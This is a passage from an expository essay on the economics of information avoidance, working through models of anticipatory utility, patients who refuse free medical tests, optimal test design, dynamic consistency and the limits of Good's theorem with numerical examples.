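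Kőszegi proves more generally that if any continuous distribution of diagnoses is shrunk towards its average, then for almost every average the patient chooses to learn once the distribution is narrow enough. An increasing function has a slope almost everywhere, so u is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and a patient with a straight u does not mind news. Her treatment still improves in proportion to the spread, so the benefit of knowing outweighs the fear. By his account, a woman might be too afraid to see a doctor about a lump in her breast and yet go readily about an equally annoying inflammation that is very unlikely to be cancer. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning predicts the reverse, since she has more to gain from seeing a doctor about the lump. He cites reports that women whose breast symptoms were getting worse delayed longer than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing,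 though he claims only that fear is a plausible explanation.

The "almost" covers patients whose u has a kink at their current expectation. Suppose a patient's u rises by 1 per unit of health above 0.5 and by 10 per unit below it, perhaps because she would lose her job if her health fell below 0.5. If she expects exactly 0.5, a diagnosis that moves her expectation up or down by a small amount d lowers her utility by 4.5d on average. The wrong treatment lowers it by only 2d, so she refuses the diagnosis however small d is.

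A more important condition is that the loss is at least proportional to the mismatch. If it were 0.2(s − t)², a slightly wrong treatment would do almost no harm. The benefit of knowing would then shrink with the square of the spread, as the emotional harm does, and the patient in the table would stay ignorant at every spread, however small. So the result applies when a small error in treatment does real harm. If a doctor would prescribe the same thing for a whole range of diagnoses, a patient who dislikes news has no reason to find out where in the range she is.

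Minor news here means news about a minor matter, and Kőszegi warns against confusing it with a vague report about a grave illness. If patients always wanted a little information about a serious uncertainty, they would then want a little more, and would end up knowing everything. The earlier patient, with a plan worth 0.3 and a belief utility of √p, shows why a patient may not want even a little. Suppose her chance of being well is 0.3 and a test is right six times in ten. A good result would raise the chance to 0.39 and a bad one would lower it to 0.22. She would plan for illness after either result, so the test has no decision value, and she refuses it because it would slightly lower her belief utility on average.

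### When anxiety makes no difference

Some patients want the diagnosis however much they fear it, because the health they expect from choosing a treatment uninformed is no better than the health they would have with the worst diagnosis properly treated. Suppose the possible diagnoses are 0 and 1, and each unit of mismatch between treatment and diagnosis lowers health by a full unit instead of 0.2. An uninformed patient then expects a health of 0 whichever treatment she chooses from 0 to 1. Even the worst diagnosis would not lower that expectation, so she has no reason to avoid finding out.

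If a patient who stays ignorant expects anything better than the worst diagnosis, some shape of u will make her refuse the test. The patient facing 0.45 or 0.55 chose to learn, but a more fearful one, whose u has a slope of 1 above 0.49 and 10 below it, would not. For her, the bad diagnosis, 0.45, has a utility of 0.09 and the good one 0.55, an average of 0.32, while ignorance gives her 0.49. An observer who knows only the medical facts can therefore identify some patients who are certain to take a test, but can never be certain that a patient will refuse one.

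Anxiety also has no effect if every possible diagnosis is fully curable. Health in the second period is then −l(s, t), since the right treatment always restores the patient to the same level. No diagnosis is bad news, so the left side of the condition is zero and she always learns. Kőszegi gives the example of diarrhoea, which is easy to cure whether it comes from food poisoning or a stomach virus. Anxiety in this model also cannot make anyone neglect precautions that need no diagnosis, such as sunscreen or hard hats, because they improve expected health without any news.

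The model also lets the patient have any treatment without a diagnosis. This is unrealistic for cancer, which doctors treat only after finding it. *The Impact of Health-Related Emotions on Belief Formation and Behavior*, a later paper whose model adds disappointment to anxiety, points to this assumption behind the result on minor news. But Kőszegi argues that dropping it would not affect his results. This holds for minor news because restricting an undiagnosed patient's options can only increase her loss from staying ignorant, which makes learning more attractive.

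### The best doctor or none

Kőszegi considers a doctor who observes s with some random error, and shows that, under certain conditions, a patient who is willing to see any doctor prefers a more accurate one. Fear of a full diagnosis may then keep her from seeing a doctor at all, but it does not lead her to choose a mediocre one who would tell her less.

His conditions are that s follows a normal distribution, that the loss is l|s − t| with l now a constant, and that u(h) = −e^(−rh), where r measures how averse the patient is to news. With this u, her aversion is the same at every level of expected health. A gamble on her expected health with variance v then costs her exactly rv/2, in units of health. Let σ be the standard deviation of her belief about s before the visit and τ the standard deviation that remains after it. The visit spreads her expected health with variance σ² − τ², and afterwards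 the treatment misses by 0.8τ on average. If μ is her initial expectation of s, a visit that leaves her with uncertainty τ is therefore worth

μ − rσ²/2 − 0.8lτ + rτ²/2

The visit affects only the last two terms. Their sum is a parabola in τ that opens upwards, so its highest point on any interval is at one of the ends. Here the ends are τ = 0, a perfect doctor, and τ = σ, no doctor.

Suppose l is 0.2 and r is 1. A patient whose uncertainty σ is 0.5 does best not to see a doctor. A perfect doctor would leave her worse off by 0.045 units of health. A doctor who halved her uncertainty would leave her worse off by 0.054, because she would get much of the fright and too little help with the treatment. If her σ were 0.25, she would go to the best doctor available. She does better to see a doctor only when σ is below about 1.6l/r, or 0.32 here, so this patient too wants to know about minor matters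 but not grave ones.

Kőszegi points out that the conclusion depends on the conditions. If a rough diagnosis were enough to choose the treatment well, further accuracy would add only fear. If the patient were indifferent to news near her current belief and terrified of it further away, she would want some information but not much. The patient in the table is an example. The square root falls most steeply near zero, so her aversion grows as her prospects get worse. When her health is either 0 or 1, her utility is 0.5 with a perfect doctor, 0.632 with no doctor and 0.645 with a doctor who is right two times in three, so she would rather see him than any other doctor.

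Some people do seem to prefer less accurate medical information. In *New Developments in Physician Agency*, a survey of economic models of doctors and patients, Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005) describe their own model, in which anxious people look up their health on the internet, which tells them far less than a doctor or a test would. This partial information lets them improve their decisions a little without a large increase in fear.

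### Precise good news and vague bad news

Imperfect tests can differ not only in accuracy but also in whether their errors are mostly false positives or mostly false negatives, and a patient may care a great deal which. Schweizer and Szech (2017), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, worked out which test would be best for a person with anticipatory feelings if a doctor could design any test. Their main example is Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that usually appears around age 40, damages body and mind, and has no cure. Someone with one affected parent has a 0.5 chance of having inherited it, and a genetic test can determine with near certainty whether they have.

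They write the patient's utility at belief b, her probability of staying healthy, as

V(b) = θUₐ(b) + (1 − θ)uₚ(b)

where Uₐ is her anticipatory utility, uₚ is the value of the best life plan she can make at that belief, and θ is the weight she puts on feelings. Anticipatory utility is concave, and the value of planning is convex, so V may bend one way for some beliefs and the other way for the rest. Her physical health enters separately and, as before, has no bearing on the choice.

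A graph of V shows which test is best. A string stretched tightly over the graph forms the lowest concave curve that never passes below V. The string's height at her prior is the highest expected utility that any test can give her. If the string touches the graph at her prior, no test will help her. If it is above the graph there, that part of the string is a straight segment that touches the graph at two points, and the best test moves her belief to one of those points. She never needs a test with more than two results.

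For the patient who values a belief p that she is healthy at √p and a plan that fits her actual health at 0.3, the string leaves the graph at a belief of 0.22 and meets it again at 1. If her prior is 0.5, her best test tells 72 per cent of healthy people that they are certainly healthy and gives everyone else, including all those who will fall ill, the same bad result. After a bad result, she still has a 0.22 chance of being healthy.

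| Test | Her belief after a bad result | Her belief after a good result | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.357 |
| Infallible | 0 | 1 | 1.300 |
| Right eight times in ten | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.411 |
| Best for her | 0.22 | 1 | 1.417 |

She benefits from being certain of good news because it improves both her mood and her plan, but being certain of bad news would take away the last of her hope. Her best test is only slightly better for her than the ordinary test, which is right eight times in ten.

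Schweizer and Szech show that when V is concave for pessimistic beliefs and convex for optimistic ones, the best test either takes this form or reveals nothing. This patient's V does not have exactly that shape, but the string method works for any continuous curve. They also show that the best test becomes more informative as θ falls and planning matters more. With enough weight on planning, the infallible test is best.

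Laboratories could make such a test by mixing blood samples. Suppose a second person, who also has a 0.5 chance of carrying the mutation, agrees to have her blood mixed with the patient's. A clean mixture, which has a chance of 0.25, proves that both are healthy. A positive mixture means that at least one of them carries the mutation, and leaves each with a one-in-three chance of being healthy. This test gives the patient a total of 1.408, most of what the best test could give her. Nobody learns either person's status unless the mixture is clean, so the doctor has nothing to hide. Doctors also would not need to know exactly how a patient's feelings depend on her beliefs. Schweizer and Szech suggest offering a short menu of tests that clear a quarter, a half or three quarters of healthy people and never clear an ill one. The patient would choose the three-quarters test, which gives her almost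 the same utility as her ideal test.

People who are probably healthy seem to want tests more than people who are probably ill, and the economists Eliaz and Spiegler argued in 2006 that anticipatory utility cannot explain this. They proved that if an infallible test is the best or the worst test for someone who is nearly certain either way, it is the best or the worst for everyone with the same utility function, whatever their prior. Schweizer and Szech reply that under their conditions the infallible test is usually neither, because some partly informative test is better and another test, or no test, is worse. Their reply has some force even when the infallible test is the worst for everyone, as it is for people who share this patient's utility. All of these people refuse the infallible test, but those with less than a 0.22 chance of being well refuse every test, while those with a better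 chance accept the coarse one.

They also found a second reason a patient might want this kind of test. People often treat the difference between a 0.9 and a 1.0 chance as larger than that between 0.5 and 0.6. If a patient's mood depends on chances distorted in this way, a result that makes her certain she is healthy especially appeals to her, and she may want the coarse test even if she has no plans to make and no aversion to news as such.

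### A doctor who cares how the patient feels

In the designs above, the doctor commits in advance to a test and learns only what the patient learns. Usually the doctor sees the result first and then decides what to tell her. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, asked how much an expert should tell a listener whose beliefs affect her welfare. Barigozzi and Levaggi explain the model through a patient awaiting an operation that is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. The doctor knows which, can prove it to her, and cares only about her welfare.

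Let p be the patient's probability that the operation is low-risk. Her feelings before it are worth

ap − b(p − ½)²

to her if she dislikes early news, and ap + b(p − ½)² if she wants it. The term ap makes her happier the better she thinks her prospects are, and b measures how much she minds or enjoys moving away from complete uncertainty. A second term, for the operation itself, does not depend on what the doctor tells her.

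A patient who wants early news should get it. For a patient who dislikes it, the doctor would do best to keep silent whatever the risk. With a = 1 and b = 1, silence leaves her belief at p = ½ and gives her a utility of 0.5. Learning that the risk is low gives her 0.75, and learning that it is high gives her −0.25, so full disclosure gives her 0.25 on average.

The doctor cannot keep to this plan. If he finds that the risk is low, telling her will raise her utility from 0.5 to 0.75, and since he cares about her, he tells her. She knows this, so if he says nothing, she concludes that the risk is high and feels as if he had told her. In equilibrium he tells every patient everything, even those who wanted to remain ignorant and whom he would have preferred not to tell. In this example the problem arises if a is more than half of b, so that good news cheers her up despite her dislike of early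 resolution. Otherwise even good news would upset her, and he could credibly stay silent. The problem would also disappear if he could commit to never looking at the result, or if the laboratory mixed the samples.

According to Caplin and Leahy, a utility function derived in the standard way from people's choices cannot settle what the expert should disclose. A doctor who knows that the risk is low has to judge how the patient feels when she believes it is p = ½. Her choices about tests do not reveal how she values that position, because she cannot choose to believe something she knows is wrong. The lotteries that seemed artificial in the earlier account of their axioms, in which a person's belief differs from the true chance, describe an ordinary situation in a hospital.

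Barigozzi and Levaggi also describe a later model by Kőszegi in which the doctor cannot prove the diagnosis and the patient has to choose a treatment. The doctor could tell her she is fine whatever the diagnosis, so she has no reason to believe it, and his treatment recommendation becomes almost the only way to convey news. To make her feel better, he leans towards the treatment that suits a good diagnosis. She anticipates this, so she expects to get the wrong treatment some of the time. His attempt to comfort her therefore lowers her expected health and makes her more anxious.

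### Persuading someone who avoids tests

A doctor who cares only about a patient's health faces a different problem, because the patient can refuse the test. *Information Greenhouse* (Chen, 2026) studies a patient who may be ill and must take a free, infallible test before she can be treated. Treatment improves an ill patient's chance of ending up healthy, but she bears a cost that the doctor ignores. The doctor can't control the test result, only what he tells her about the prognosis for an ill person who goes untreated, which may be good or bad. He can tell her before the test, after it or both.

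Bad news about the untreated disease makes a patient more willing to accept treatment if she turns out to be ill, but it may also put her off the test. Chen separates patients according to whether they take or refuse the test when they believe the worst about the untreated disease. Suppose that a patient has a 0.5 chance of being well, with a payoff of 1, that the untreated disease is always ruinous, with a payoff of 0, and that her anticipatory utility is the square root of her expected final payoff. Refusing the test gives her √0.5, or about 0.707. If treatment has a net payoff of 0.3, taking the test gives her the average of 1 and √0.3, which is about 0.774, so she takes it. If treatment has a net payoff of 0.1, the average is about 0.658, so she refuses. The dividing line is a net payoff of about 0.17. In this example, frightening people about a disease encourages testing when the treatment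 is good and discourages it when the treatment is poor.

When fear makes patients more likely to take a test, the doctor's best policy is to warn them beforehand, unless they are already pessimistic. He tells pessimistic patients nothing. He sometimes tells more optimistic patients that their prognosis is good, and otherwise gives them a message that leaves them worried enough to take the test and accept treatment.

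Warnings before the test don't bring in patients who stay away out of fear. The doctor can sometimes persuade them to take the test by promising comfort afterwards, the policy that gives the paper its title. He commits in advance to sending a patient who turns out to be ill one of two messages. One reveals that her prognosis without treatment is bad, and she accepts treatment. The other is reassuring, and he sends it whenever the prognosis is good and some of the time when it is bad. The promise makes a bad test result easier to face, but some patients who need treatment decline it because the doctor has reassured them.

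The promise has no effect unless the patient believes it. She can foresee that if the test shows she is ill, the doctor would do better for her health by warning her. Chen shows that if the doctor cannot commit to a policy, no message persuades this kind of patient to take the test. Commitment alone is not enough. The doctor must also tell a patient who refuses the test the full truth about her prognosis without treatment, which penalizes refusal because she dislikes learning it. If she can avoid hearing anything by declining the whole consultation at the start, no policy brings her to treatment. A clinic seems unlikely to press a full prognosis on someone who has just declined to be tested, so the scheme may have little practical use for the patients who most need it.

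Reassurance also helps with some patients who would take the test out of fear, if they can skip the consultation. Patients with intermediate beliefs about their prognosis may skip it if they expect only warnings. The doctor can attract them by promising that what he tells them before the test will sometimes be reassuring even when the prognosis is bad. Very pessimistic patients will come without this promise, and very optimistic patients will stay away whatever he does.

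In an extension, Chen lets the doctor design the report of the diagnosis, as Schweizer and Szech do, but this doctor cares only about health. Both good and bad news may then be imprecise. The more confident the patient is of being well, the less she gains from a test, and the more often the doctor has to give ill patients good news for her to accept the test. The good news therefore becomes less conclusive, while the bad news becomes, if anything, more precise. Beyond a certain level of confidence, no report will lead her to get treated.

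## Does refusing information show that the agent is dynamically inconsistent?

An agent can refuse useful information without any conflict between her earlier and later selves. Feelings about the future can create such a conflict, so it is reasonable to suspect one when a patient turns down a free test that would have improved her plans. She spares herself some dread now, but later has to live with a plan she made in ignorance.

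A person is dynamically consistent if her later selves want to carry out the plan that her earlier self judged best. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) defines the property for decision trees. If two trees differ only in what follows one fork and she prefers the first tree today, then on reaching that fork she must prefer what follows it in the first tree. To show that she violates this condition, an observer needs her rankings of the same options at two different dates, and a single refusal at the clinic provides only one ranking.

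### A test taken after the wait

Suppose the clinic offers the patient the same infallible test after her years of waiting, shortly before she has to choose a plan. Her health will become apparent soon afterward, so a result from this test leaves no time for hope or dread. Her belief utility is still √p, where p is her probability of being well, and a plan that fits her health is still worth 0.3.

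| | Utility of her belief while waiting | Expected future health | Expected value of the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.300 |
| She never learns | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.357 |
| She learns late | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.507 |

If she learns late, she can stay hopeful while she waits and still choose the plan that fits the result. Knowing that a test is coming does not make the wait worse, because her mood depends on her probability of being well, which stays at 0.5 until the result arrives.

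When the gap comes, only her health and her plan are still ahead of her. Taking the test is then worth 0.80 and skipping it 0.65, so she takes it, as she always meant to. Refusing the test at first and accepting the same test years later are both part of one plan, and her earlier and later selves agree on it. A doctor who saw both choices might still conclude that she had changed her mind.

If the clinic offers the test only once, at the start, she refuses it and gets 1.357. After the wait, she might wish she had the result, since it would improve the rest of her life by 0.15. This regret does not make her dynamically inconsistent, because dynamic consistency concerns choices that are still open, and she can no longer take the test.

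### Consistent agents who prefer to learn late

Kreps and Porteus's preferences over temporal lotteries, from their 1978 paper, guarantee this agreement in every decision problem. As Kubler and colleagues set them out, a person works out the value of a decision tree backwards from its end, using a rule of the form

value now = W(c, E[value next period])

Here c is what she consumes now, E is the average over the forks immediately ahead, and W is a function that is strictly increasing in its second argument. Expected-utility theory is the case where W is linear in that argument.

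She is consistent because W always rises with the average value next period. If two trees differ only after one fork, and she has some chance of reaching that fork, the tree with the better continuation there has the higher average value next period and therefore the higher value now. Her ranking today therefore matches her ranking at the fork.

Her attitude to timing depends on the curvature of W. If she learns now which of two futures she will have, she gets the average of W at the values of the two futures. If she learns next period, she gets W at the average of those values. By Jensen's inequality, she prefers to learn late if W is concave and early if it is convex. So if W is increasing everywhere and concave, she is dynamically consistent and still averse to early news.

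Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, explain how to compare early and late news fairly when the person also has choices to make. The uninformed person writes a contingent plan, such as "plan for health if I am well and for illness if I am ill", which takes effect when the uncertainty resolves. Her choices then fit the facts whether she hears early or late, so any remaining preference is about when she hears. The patient could do this by asking her sister to open the result and make the arrangements without telling her. If she could not guess the result from the arrangements, this would be worth 1.507 to her, the same as learning late. It would be worth 0.207 more than learning now, and that difference comes entirely from her emotions.

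A patient with Kreps and Porteus's preferences can refuse a useful test. Suppose her mood while she waits is √v, where v is the expected value of everything her later self will care about, including her health and her plan. Her total utility is v + √v, which is concave and increasing in v. Suppose also that a fitting plan is worth 0.1.

| | v | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| She learns now | 1.1 or 0.1, with equal chances | 1.283 |
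| She never learns | 0.55 | 1.292 |
| She learns late | 0.6 | 1.375 |

She would rather never learn than learn now, although the test would improve her plan. If a fitting plan were worth 0.3, she would take the test at once, partly because even a bad result would leave her with a good plan to look forward to. In both cases her later self wants the highest v, and so does her earlier self, because no part of her total rises when v falls. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, extended their preferences from lotteries to strategies for a sequence of decisions, so the argument applies beyond a single clinic visit.

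A dynamically consistent agent may even have to care about when she learns things. Economists often want to describe a person who strongly dislikes risk but doesn't much mind if her consumption varies from year to year, or the reverse. Kreps and Porteus proved that if someone with the kind of preferences they study is indifferent to when she learns things, she is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and in the usual version of that theory one number determines both attitudes. Within their framework, then, anyone who keeps the attitudes separate has to care about timing. In a common special case, she prefers early news if she minds risk more than uneven consumption, and late news if the reverse is true.

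The alternative is to give up consistency. Selden and Stux proposed a model in 1978 in which a person replaces each future year's uncertain consumption with the certain amount she would consider equally good, and then values the resulting stream. By construction, she is indifferent to when news arrives. But she recalculates these amounts as it does, and the plan that looked best last year may no longer look best. Indifference to the timing of news therefore doesn't guarantee consistency. Kubler and colleagues show that in some investment problems with restricted asset returns, the Selden–Stux saver never has reason to revise her plan.

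### Hoping for something the later self won't do

Caplin and Leahy remark that their model includes Kreps and Porteus's agent as its time-consistent special case. In the general model, a person's mood can depend on any feature of the lottery she is awaiting, including features that matter less to her later self. In the special case, her mood depends only on how much her later self will value the lottery, as with the patient whose mood was √v.

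The original patient, whose mood is √p, falls outside the special case because her mood depends on her health and not on her plan. This causes no problem with the test, which cannot change her chance of being well. But suppose that at the end of the wait she can have an operation that raises this chance from 0.5 to 0.6 and causes pain equal to 0.12 in utility. Whatever she had planned, her later self would decline, because the gain of 0.1 in expected health is less than the pain. Her earlier self also counts the better mood she would have during the wait, which adds about 0.067 (√0.6 − √0.5). This brings the total benefit to 0.167, which exceeds the pain, so she would give up as much as about 0.047 in utility to bind her later self to have the operation.

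The patient is therefore consistent about the test but not about the operation. The conflict arises because her later self can change a prospect that her earlier self has spent years looking forward to, and ignores how her choice affects those years. Her aversion to information doesn't cause the conflict. If her mood were simply p, she would be indifferent to useless news, but her two selves would disagree more about the operation, because the prospect of it would add 0.1 to her mood.

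The patient whose mood is √v has no such conflict. Her v is 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 with the operation and 0.5 without it. The operation would leave her a little less hopeful while she waits, and both selves would rather not have it.

### Anxiety that has already been spent

The same conflict can arise without a test. A person chooses, after a waiting period, between a safe option worth 0.50 and a risky one with an expected value of 0.55. If she expects to take the risk, she is anxious during the wait, which lowers her utility by 0.10. At the start of the wait, the risky option is therefore worth 0.45 to her, and she prefers the safe one. By the end, the anxiety is over, so she compares 0.55 with 0.50 and takes the risk.

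By the time she chooses, nothing she does can change how anxious she has been. Choosing the safe option won't undo any worry she has felt, and taking the risk won't make her anxious in retrospect if she has been calm. Her later self is therefore right to ignore past anxiety. But her earlier self still has the anxiety ahead of her, and it depends on what her later self will do. She foresees that she will take the risk, worries, and ends up with 0.45. If she could commit to the safe option at the start, she would have 0.50, so she would give up as much as 0.05 to do so.

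This person is dynamically inconsistent but not averse to information. An unresolved risk makes her anxious, and learning the outcome at the outset would end her anxiety. The patient awaiting her test refuses early news but is dynamically consistent, so neither information aversion nor dynamic inconsistency is evidence of the other.

Ergin and Sarver identify a preference for fewer options as one way inconsistency shows in behaviour. They assume that people never have this preference, but note that the agents in Caplin and Leahy's model, and in a later one by the economist Larry Epstein, can have it. If such an agent starts with only the safe option, a free chance to switch to the risky one at the end of the wait lowers her utility from 0.50 to 0.45, so she would rather not have it. The patient with a late test would welcome the extra opportunity, which raises her utility from 1.357 to 1.507.

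It might seem that the earlier and later selves disagree only because the later one has stopped caring about the wait. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, shows that they can disagree even if both selves care about it equally. Suppose each self assigns the following utilities to the combination of what the person expected and what she then does:

| | She takes the safe option | She takes the risk |
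|---|---|---|
| She expected to take the safe option | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| She expected to take the risk | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Both selves prefer expecting safety and choosing it (0.50) to expecting the risk and taking it (0.45). By the time the later self chooses, though, the expectation is already set, and the risk is better in either row. Kőszegi gives the example of a diner who would like to expect a light meal and eat one, but would like even more to expect a light meal and then surprise herself with a rich one. She can predict that she would choose the rich meal, so she expects it, eats it, and enjoys the evening less than if she could have stuck to the light one.

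Loewenstein, as well as Caplin and Leahy, had already argued that the passing of feelings could cause inconsistency, but in both accounts the two selves have different utility functions. In Kőszegi's example they share the same utility function and conflict only because the choice is made after the expectation has formed.

### Planning for a self who will not listen

Economists distinguish several ways of dealing with a later self like this, and Kubler and colleagues define three. A resolute person makes the best plan at the start and carries it out even if her preferences change. In the risk example, she takes the safe option and gets 0.50. A naive person makes the same plan without realizing that she will abandon it. She waits calmly, takes the risk, and gets 0.55. A sophisticated person predicts her later choice and takes it into account when planning. She expects to take the risk, worries,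 and gets 0.45.

Caplin and Leahy use the sophisticated approach, also known as consistent planning, which goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. The agent works out what her later self would do in each situation she might leave her in, and takes those choices as given. She then picks the best plan that her later self would actually follow. She would give up 0.03 to have the risky option removed, which leaves her with 0.47, but she would refuse to give up 0.06 and would accept 0.45 instead.

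The naive person does best, but only because her beliefs are wrong. Kőszegi notes that a person who gets utility from anticipation may prefer not to be rational, whereas someone who cares only about physical outcomes never would. His model and Caplin and Leahy's rule out such mistakes by assuming that people predict their own behaviour correctly. Kőszegi defends this strong assumption partly by arguing that predicting oneself is easier than predicting other people, which ordinary game theory requires.

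Caplin and Leahy can work backwards from the last choice because the later self's preferences don't depend on what the earlier self expected. Kőszegi allows this dependence. For example, a woman recovering from knee surgery may find it easier to train hard if she expects to get back to top form. How hard she will train then depends on what she expects, which itself depends on how hard she will train, so she cannot settle either one first.

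He solves this with a condition that he calls personal equilibrium. An expectation and an action form an equilibrium if the later self, given that expectation, likes that action best, and the action produces exactly the outcomes that she expected. Someone who knows herself cannot hold an expectation that fails this test. In the table above, expecting the safe option fails, because someone who expects it takes the risk. Expecting the risk passes, so it is the only personal equilibrium there.

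Some situations have more than one equilibrium. Suppose a person can choose between effort and idleness. If she expects to make an effort, effort gives her a utility of 3 and idleness gives her 2. If she expects to be idle, effort gives her 0 and idleness gives her 1. Either expectation leads her to do what she expected, so both are equilibria. An optimist and a pessimist with identical preferences can therefore end up with utilities of 3 and 1, respectively.

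Kőszegi argues that the pessimist is not inconsistent, even though she would pay to bind herself to effort, because her later self would willingly make the effort if she had expected to. Binding would correct her expectation, whereas for the anxious person it would override a choice that her later self was determined to make. He therefore rejects the common definition, on which a person is inconsistent whenever she would pay for a commitment. On his definition, she is consistent if, whenever her later self would want to depart from an expectation by doing something else, her earlier self would also have preferred to expect and do that other thing.

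Unchosen options can also affect behavior. In another of Kőszegi's examples, the woman with the injured knee wants to expect to train hard and then do it. If she also has the option of doing a mediocre job, she would give in to it whenever she expected to train hard. She knows this, so she loses her optimism and doesn't train at all. If the mediocre option is replaced with a motivating trainer, she trains hard by herself, because being able to call on the trainer stops her from believing that she will do nothing.

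Kőszegi proves that, under a mild technical condition, a person who gets utility from anticipation behaves exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer unless she has a preference about useless information, is time-inconsistent, or can have more than one set of self-fulfilling expectations. The theorem fails if any of these three exceptions is dropped, so a time-consistent person can still differ from the standard agent because she has a preference about useless information. A second theorem states that a time-consistent person behaves as Kreps and Porteus's model predicts if her later self's utility is the sum of one term for past expectations and another for outcomes.

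In Kőszegi's model, an agent may also refuse information for reasons unrelated to hope or dread during the wait. Suppose a job seeker is equally likely to get a great job, a mediocre one or a bad one. She doesn't mind uncertainty as such, but she dislikes disappointment more than she likes a pleasant surprise. In Kőszegi's example, this difference is 24 for the great and bad jobs, 2 for great and mediocre, and 1 for mediocre and bad.

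If she knows nothing until the outcome arrives, these differences lower her utility by 3 on average. If she learns everything in advance, the outcome matches her expectation and she loses nothing. Suppose someone offers to tell her only whether she has got the mediocre job. Two times in three the answer is no, and she then waits with an even chance of a great or a bad job, which lowers her utility by 6. The average loss is 4, so she refuses the partial news, although she would accept the full truth. Her only decision is what to hear, and no later self has a choice to make, so her refusal cannot come from a conflict with a later self.

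Some people avoid information because their preferences are dynamically inconsistent. Kőszegi notes that someone who gives too much weight to immediate pleasures may stay ignorant so that her later self will not have the facts that would lead her to abandon her present plans.

### Can anyone make money out of her refusal?

Philosophers and economists often test a set of preferences by asking whether a trader could exploit someone who has them. The standard case is a money pump, in which a person accepts a series of trades that leaves her with what she had at the start and less money. Paying for something she wants is not a money pump, even if other people can't see why she wants it.

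A consistent agent who foresees the trades on offer can't be money-pumped, whatever her attitude to information. She ranks whole temporal lotteries, which include when she will learn things, and accepts a trade only if it leads to something she ranks higher. Her later selves rank the remaining options the same way. Any series of trades she accepts must therefore leave her with something she ranks above her starting point, so she can't end up back where she started with less money.

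The patient can still end up paying the clinic to withhold her result and later paying it to reveal the result, which looks foolish. Suppose that money and utility exchange one for one, and that the clinic will tell her the result now unless she pays it not to. If it will also give her the result free at the end of the wait, she will pay up to 0.207 to avoid hearing it now, which is the difference in utility between learning late and learning now. If it charges her for the late result, she will pay up to 0.15 for it when the time comes.

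The first payment buys a few years of hope, and the second buys a plan that fits her health. By the time she makes the second payment, she has had the hope, so she is not back where she started. If she knows from the beginning that the late result will cost 0.15, silence is worth only 0.057 to her. The two payments then total at most 0.207, which is what hopeful waiting is worth to her.

A clinic could get more from her by hiding the second price. It could charge her 0.207 to withhold the result and then 0.15 to reveal it, leaving her with 1.150 instead of the 1.300 she would have had by hearing it at the start. But this requires deceiving her about a price, which would work just as well on someone with no feelings about information, such as a person who buys a cheap printer without knowing what the ink costs.

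The agent in Good's theorem never expects to lose by free and accurate information, so nobody can threaten her with it. The patient, however, will pay someone who credibly threatens to tell her the truth. This makes her vulnerable to extortion, just as a person who dislikes noise is vulnerable to a neighbour who threatens to play the drums. She would have been better off if the threat had never been made, but the person making it has to be able to harm her. A trader who can only make offers, which she is free to decline, gets nothing from her except payment for things she wants.

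The amounts people would pay for their preferred timing can still count against a model. Kubler and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Larry Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki on a model of asset prices whose consumers have Kreps–Porteus-type preferences. With the usual parameters, these consumers would give up about 30 per cent of their lifetime consumption to have all their risks resolved early, though they could do nothing with the information. Kubler and colleagues call such premia implausibly large. They also cite an experiment by Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer in which about 40 per cent of subjects had no preference about timing. Across all subjects, the amounts people would pay correlated negatively with the amounts the model predicted from their other choices. These findings are evidence against the model as a description of people, but they do not make its consumers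 irrational, since consumers who pay the premium get the early news they wanted.

The anxious person with the risky option is easier to exploit. Suppose that at the start of the wait, a broker offers to take the risky option from her for a fee of 0.04. She prefers being bound to the safe option, so she pays. At the end of the wait, the broker offers to sell the risky option back for another 0.04. By then she values it at 0.05 more than the safe one, so she pays again. She ends up with the option she started with and is 0.08 poorer.

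This has the form of a money pump, although she was calmer during the wait than she would otherwise have been. It works only if she doesn't foresee the second offer. If she does, she knows she will end up with the risk and worries from the start, so the first trade is worth nothing to her and she refuses it. Consistent planning therefore protects her from the broker, but it leaves her with 0.45, and she would still pay up to 0.05 to anyone who could permanently remove the option.

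## Is this an exception to Good's theorem or a hidden cost of information?

The patient who refuses an infallible test makes consistent plans, and a trader cannot take her money for nothing without deceiving or threatening her. Yet she turns down accurate information that she could have at no charge, which Good's theorem seems to rule out. One view is that the theorem holds, because knowing would hurt her and so the test was never free. Another is that the popular moral of the theorem, that one should always look if looking is free, is false for people like her. Both views fit every number in her case, but they differ over how to describe one step of Good's proof.

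### Where the proof stops

Adding the patient's belief utility, √p, to the value of her health (1 if she is well) and of a fitting plan (0.3) gives a figure for each combination of health, plan and belief:

| Her health and her plan | She knows her health | She knows only the 0.5 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Well, planned for health | 2.300 | 2.007 |
| Well, planned for illness | 2.000 | 1.707 |
| Ill, planned for illness | 0.300 | 1.007 |
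| Ill, planned for health | 0.000 | 0.707 |

Good's proof requires the two columns to be identical. Here, compared with not knowing, the same plan in the same state of health is worth 0.293 more to her if she knows she is well and 0.707 less if she knows she is ill.

Let a* be the act she would choose without the signal, P her prior and Pₑ her posterior after signal e. Write EU(a | e, q) for the expected utility of act a, given signal e, if she lives with belief q. Whatever signal arrives, the best act is still at least as good as a*, so

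Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e, Pₑ) ≥ Σₑ P(e) EU(a* | e, Pₑ)

The left side is the value of looking first. Good's conclusion follows only if the right side equals the value of choosing now, which is Σₑ P(e) EU(a* | e, P). The two expressions differ only in the belief she holds, Pₑ or P, and for a standard agent that makes no difference. For the patient, if a* is the plan for health, the right side is the average of 2.3 and 0, or 1.150, while choosing now is worth 1.357.

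Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation is therefore only partly true of her. She can take the test and still make the plan she would have made without it, but she can't go back to feeling as she did when her chance was 0.5, so she can't fully copy an uninformed patient.

If her belief utility g is simply added to everything else she values, the damage to the theorem is easy to isolate:

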